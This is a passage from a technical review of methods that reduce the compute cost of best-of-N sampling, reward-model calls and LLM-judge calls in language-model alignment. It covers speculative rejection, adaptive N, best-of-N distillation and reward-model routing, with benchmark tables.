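The returns to a larger N also diminish quickly, so methods for reducing the cost of best-of-N are most useful when answering users.

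### Stopping weak candidates early

Sun and colleagues' method, speculative rejection, starts far more responses than the GPU could finish and drops the weak ones along the way:

1. Start a very large batch, for example 5,000 responses, and generate until memory is nearly full.
2. Score the unfinished responses with the reward model and drop the lowest-scoring fraction, such as half.
3. Continue with the rest, repeating step 2 whenever memory runs low, and return the finished response with the highest score.

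Dropping responses before they are finished can discard the one that would have scored highest, but in practice the scores of unfinished and finished responses were substantially correlated. In one example, Sun and colleagues scored 1,000 responses after 256 tokens each. Dropping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens, although nobody knows that cut-off in advance.

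With Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach in a similar time. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version because it writes shorter responses, which leaves fewer chances to drop any.

Fewer operations alone can't explain a factor of 16 or more, since even the ideal cut-off in the example reduces generation only sevenfold. Much of the gain must come from using capacity that would otherwise be idle, because short unfinished responses take up little memory and adding more of them barely slows each step. Some may also come from the software, since Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient implementation of their own method but ran best-of-N with a standard library function whose speed, they note, varies between models.

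GPT-4-Turbo's judgements of the responses, all selected with a different reward model, are less uniform. The table gives win rates against best-of-120.

| Language model | Best of 960 | Best of 3,840 | Speculative rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.5% | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 50.4% | 53.4% | 55.5% |

For Llama-3-8B, the method far outperformed the search it was supposed to approximate. One possible reason is that a response has to score well at several points to be kept, which may remove some responses that exploit the reward model only with their endings.

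Speculative rejection suits long responses and hundreds or thousands of candidates. With 16, the candidates all fit in memory anyway, so there is little to gain. It is also a poor fit for choosing which responses to label by their ensemble variance, because dropping low-scoring responses removes some of those with the highest variance.

### Choosing N for each prompt

Another approach is to stop sampling once a good response has appeared. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, sample at most two batches and decide after the first whether the second is worthwhile. They convert each reward to its rank u between 0 and 1, as in the analysis of best-of-N. If the best response so far has rank u, then M more samples raise the best rank by an expected

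M/(M + 1) − u + u^(M+1)/(M + 1)

Ten more samples add 0.038 on average if u is 0.9, but only 0.0005 if u is 0.99. The method draws the second batch if the expected gain exceeds a threshold, which is a fixed amount per response plus a fixed amount per second of delay. It predicts the delay from the time the first batch took, so it samples less when the server is busy. The rank u isn't known exactly, so a small model trained on other prompts estimates it from the first batch's rewards.

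Jacobson and colleagues tested the method in simulation, using stored rewards for four language models, three reward models and two sets of 100 prompts. The table shows how much the method saved while matching the average rank of best-of-40. The combined cost is the number of responses plus the delay, counting each second as 100 responses.

| What the savings count | Saving |
|---|---|
| Responses only | 10.1% |
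| Combined cost, delay independent of batch size | 0.0% |
| Combined cost, delay partly dependent on batch size | 2.6% |
| Combined cost, delay proportional to batch size | 28.2% |

They expect typical servers to resemble the partly dependent case, where the saving is small. The simulation also favors the method, because it assumes that delays vary widely and that the first batch's delay perfectly predicts the second's. Given the true ranks, the method would save 25.0% of the responses. Sampling one response at a time and stopping at the right moment could save up to 48.75%, but users would have to wait for many responses in a row.

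Using ranks also removes part of the reason for adapting N. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, even when all the responses are about equally good. The method therefore saves computation when the first batch happens to include a high-ranking response, whether or not the prompt is easy. A rule based on the size of the rewards could stop early when more sampling would make no noticeable difference, but only if rewards were comparable between prompts.

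In labelling jobs, all the prompts are available in advance and nobody is waiting, so a total compute budget can be divided among the prompts. Jacobson and colleagues describe AdaBoN, which samples a first batch for every prompt and gives more of the remaining budget to the prompts likely to benefit. It has no advantage for a single user request, because the entire budget goes to that request anyway.

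### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

The largest saving comes from doing the search during training, so that the model learns to imitate best-of-N. If the imitation were perfect, one ordinary sample would be as good as the best of N. BOND (best-of-N distillation) trains a language model to match the distribution that best-of-N produces. BoNBoN, which Gui and colleagues proposed alongside their theory, trains on the best and worst of N samples. Sun and colleagues note that fine-tuning on best-of-N selections played a key role in developing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

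The training soon saves more compute than it uses. Suppose a developer generates and scores 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trains a 9-billion-parameter model once on the winners. At 500 tokens per response, this takes about 6.3 × 10^18 operations, roughly what best-of-16 would add over 23,000 requests. Each request to the trained model takes 1/32 of the operations that best-of-16 would use.

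Repeating the distillation reduces the number of samples needed to match a large N. If a model perfectly imitates best-of-10, the best of 10 samples from it is as good as the best of 100 from the original, and a third round matches the best of 1,000. The three rounds take 30 samples per prompt instead of 1,000. In practice, imitation is imperfect, and errors can build up over the rounds. The model also learns whatever the reward model overrates. A developer who discovers overoptimisation with best-of-N can lower N or replace the reward model immediately, but a distilled model has to be retrained.

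Distillation therefore suits a finished system that answers many requests. While labels are still arriving, the distilled model would need continual training, as in SEA.

### Fewer calls to reward models and judges

Policy training can involve hundreds of thousands of reward-model calls. If the ensemble consists of separate models, a developer can reduce that number by using only one member for each query. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, do this with four existing reward models of about 0.6, 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their system, BayesianRouter, keeps a distribution over how useful each reward model is for different kinds of response pairs. For each pair, it draws one estimate per model and uses the model with the highest estimate to choose the better response. This is Thompson sampling over the usefulness of the reward models rather than over the true reward.

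The system makes one call where majority voting makes four, and it also did better:

| Method | Calls per pair | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 1 | 61.9 | 64.8 | 74.5 |
| Majority vote | 4 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 |
| Vote weighted by agreement | 4 | 61.7 | 63.6 | 74.3 |
| BayesianRouter | 1 | 63.2 | 66.2 | 75.7 |

The first two benchmarks measure how often a language-model judge prefers the trained model's answers, and GSM8K tests school maths. The first row shows results from the reward model that did best on each benchmark, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. The leads are one or two points, so they could be partly due to chance.

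Wu and Lu report no running times, and the number of calls is an imperfect measure of compute because the models differ in size. A call to the largest takes more than half the operations of calling all four, while a call to the smallest takes about 5%. All four models must also stay in memory. The system has to learn the models' strengths in advance by running all four on about 50,000 labelled pairs. That takes about 200,000 calls, while training on 20,000 prompts with one pair each saves only 60,000, so the preparation reduces total calls only if the developer reuses the result over several runs. Without this preparation, the system did slightly worse than the best single reward model on AlpacaEval 2.

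Routing is therefore useful for policy training with reward models that already exist. It can't help choose comparisons for human raters, because a score from one model doesn't show whether the models disagree. It would also save almost no compute for heads on a shared backbone, where the other 99 scores add very little.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much time their system saves by sending only uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table gives running times for the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench.

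| Share sent to the judge | Time, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy | Time, random pairs sent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 107 s | 87.3% | 107 s | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 245 s | 89.2% | 208 s | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 540 s | 90.6% | 361 s | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 609 s | 91.6% | 541 s | 89.1% |
| 100% | 1,113 s | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 92.3% |

Uncertain pairs take the judge longer, but choosing them still saves time. Sending the judge the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs gave the same accuracy as sending 42.5% at random, in less than half the time. The advantage was smaller on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, where sending the most uncertain 26.7% reached 76.6% accuracy in 2,200 seconds and sending 44.1% at random reached 77.1% in 2,615 seconds. These times depend heavily on how the judge is hosted. It accepted at most 200 requests per minute, and that limit accounts for about 900 of the 1,113 seconds in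 the last row of the table.

In reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues compared all pairs among four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, or roughly 117,000 pairs. At 200 requests per minute, judging every pair would take nearly ten hours, while judging only the most uncertain 18% takes less than two. The benefit to the trained model was small and noisy. The model won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard when trained without the judge, but only 26.5% when a random 6.4% of pairs were sent to the judge. Occasional calls to a more accurate judge should not make training worse, so differences of one or two points probably mean little.

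Xu and colleagues also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators. At $1.30 each, human labels for 18% of the pairs would cost about $28,000, compared with $152,000 for all of them. If training the reward model on those labels made it more certain about similar pairs, later runs would need fewer labels. Xu and colleagues didn't try such training with the judge's verdicts.
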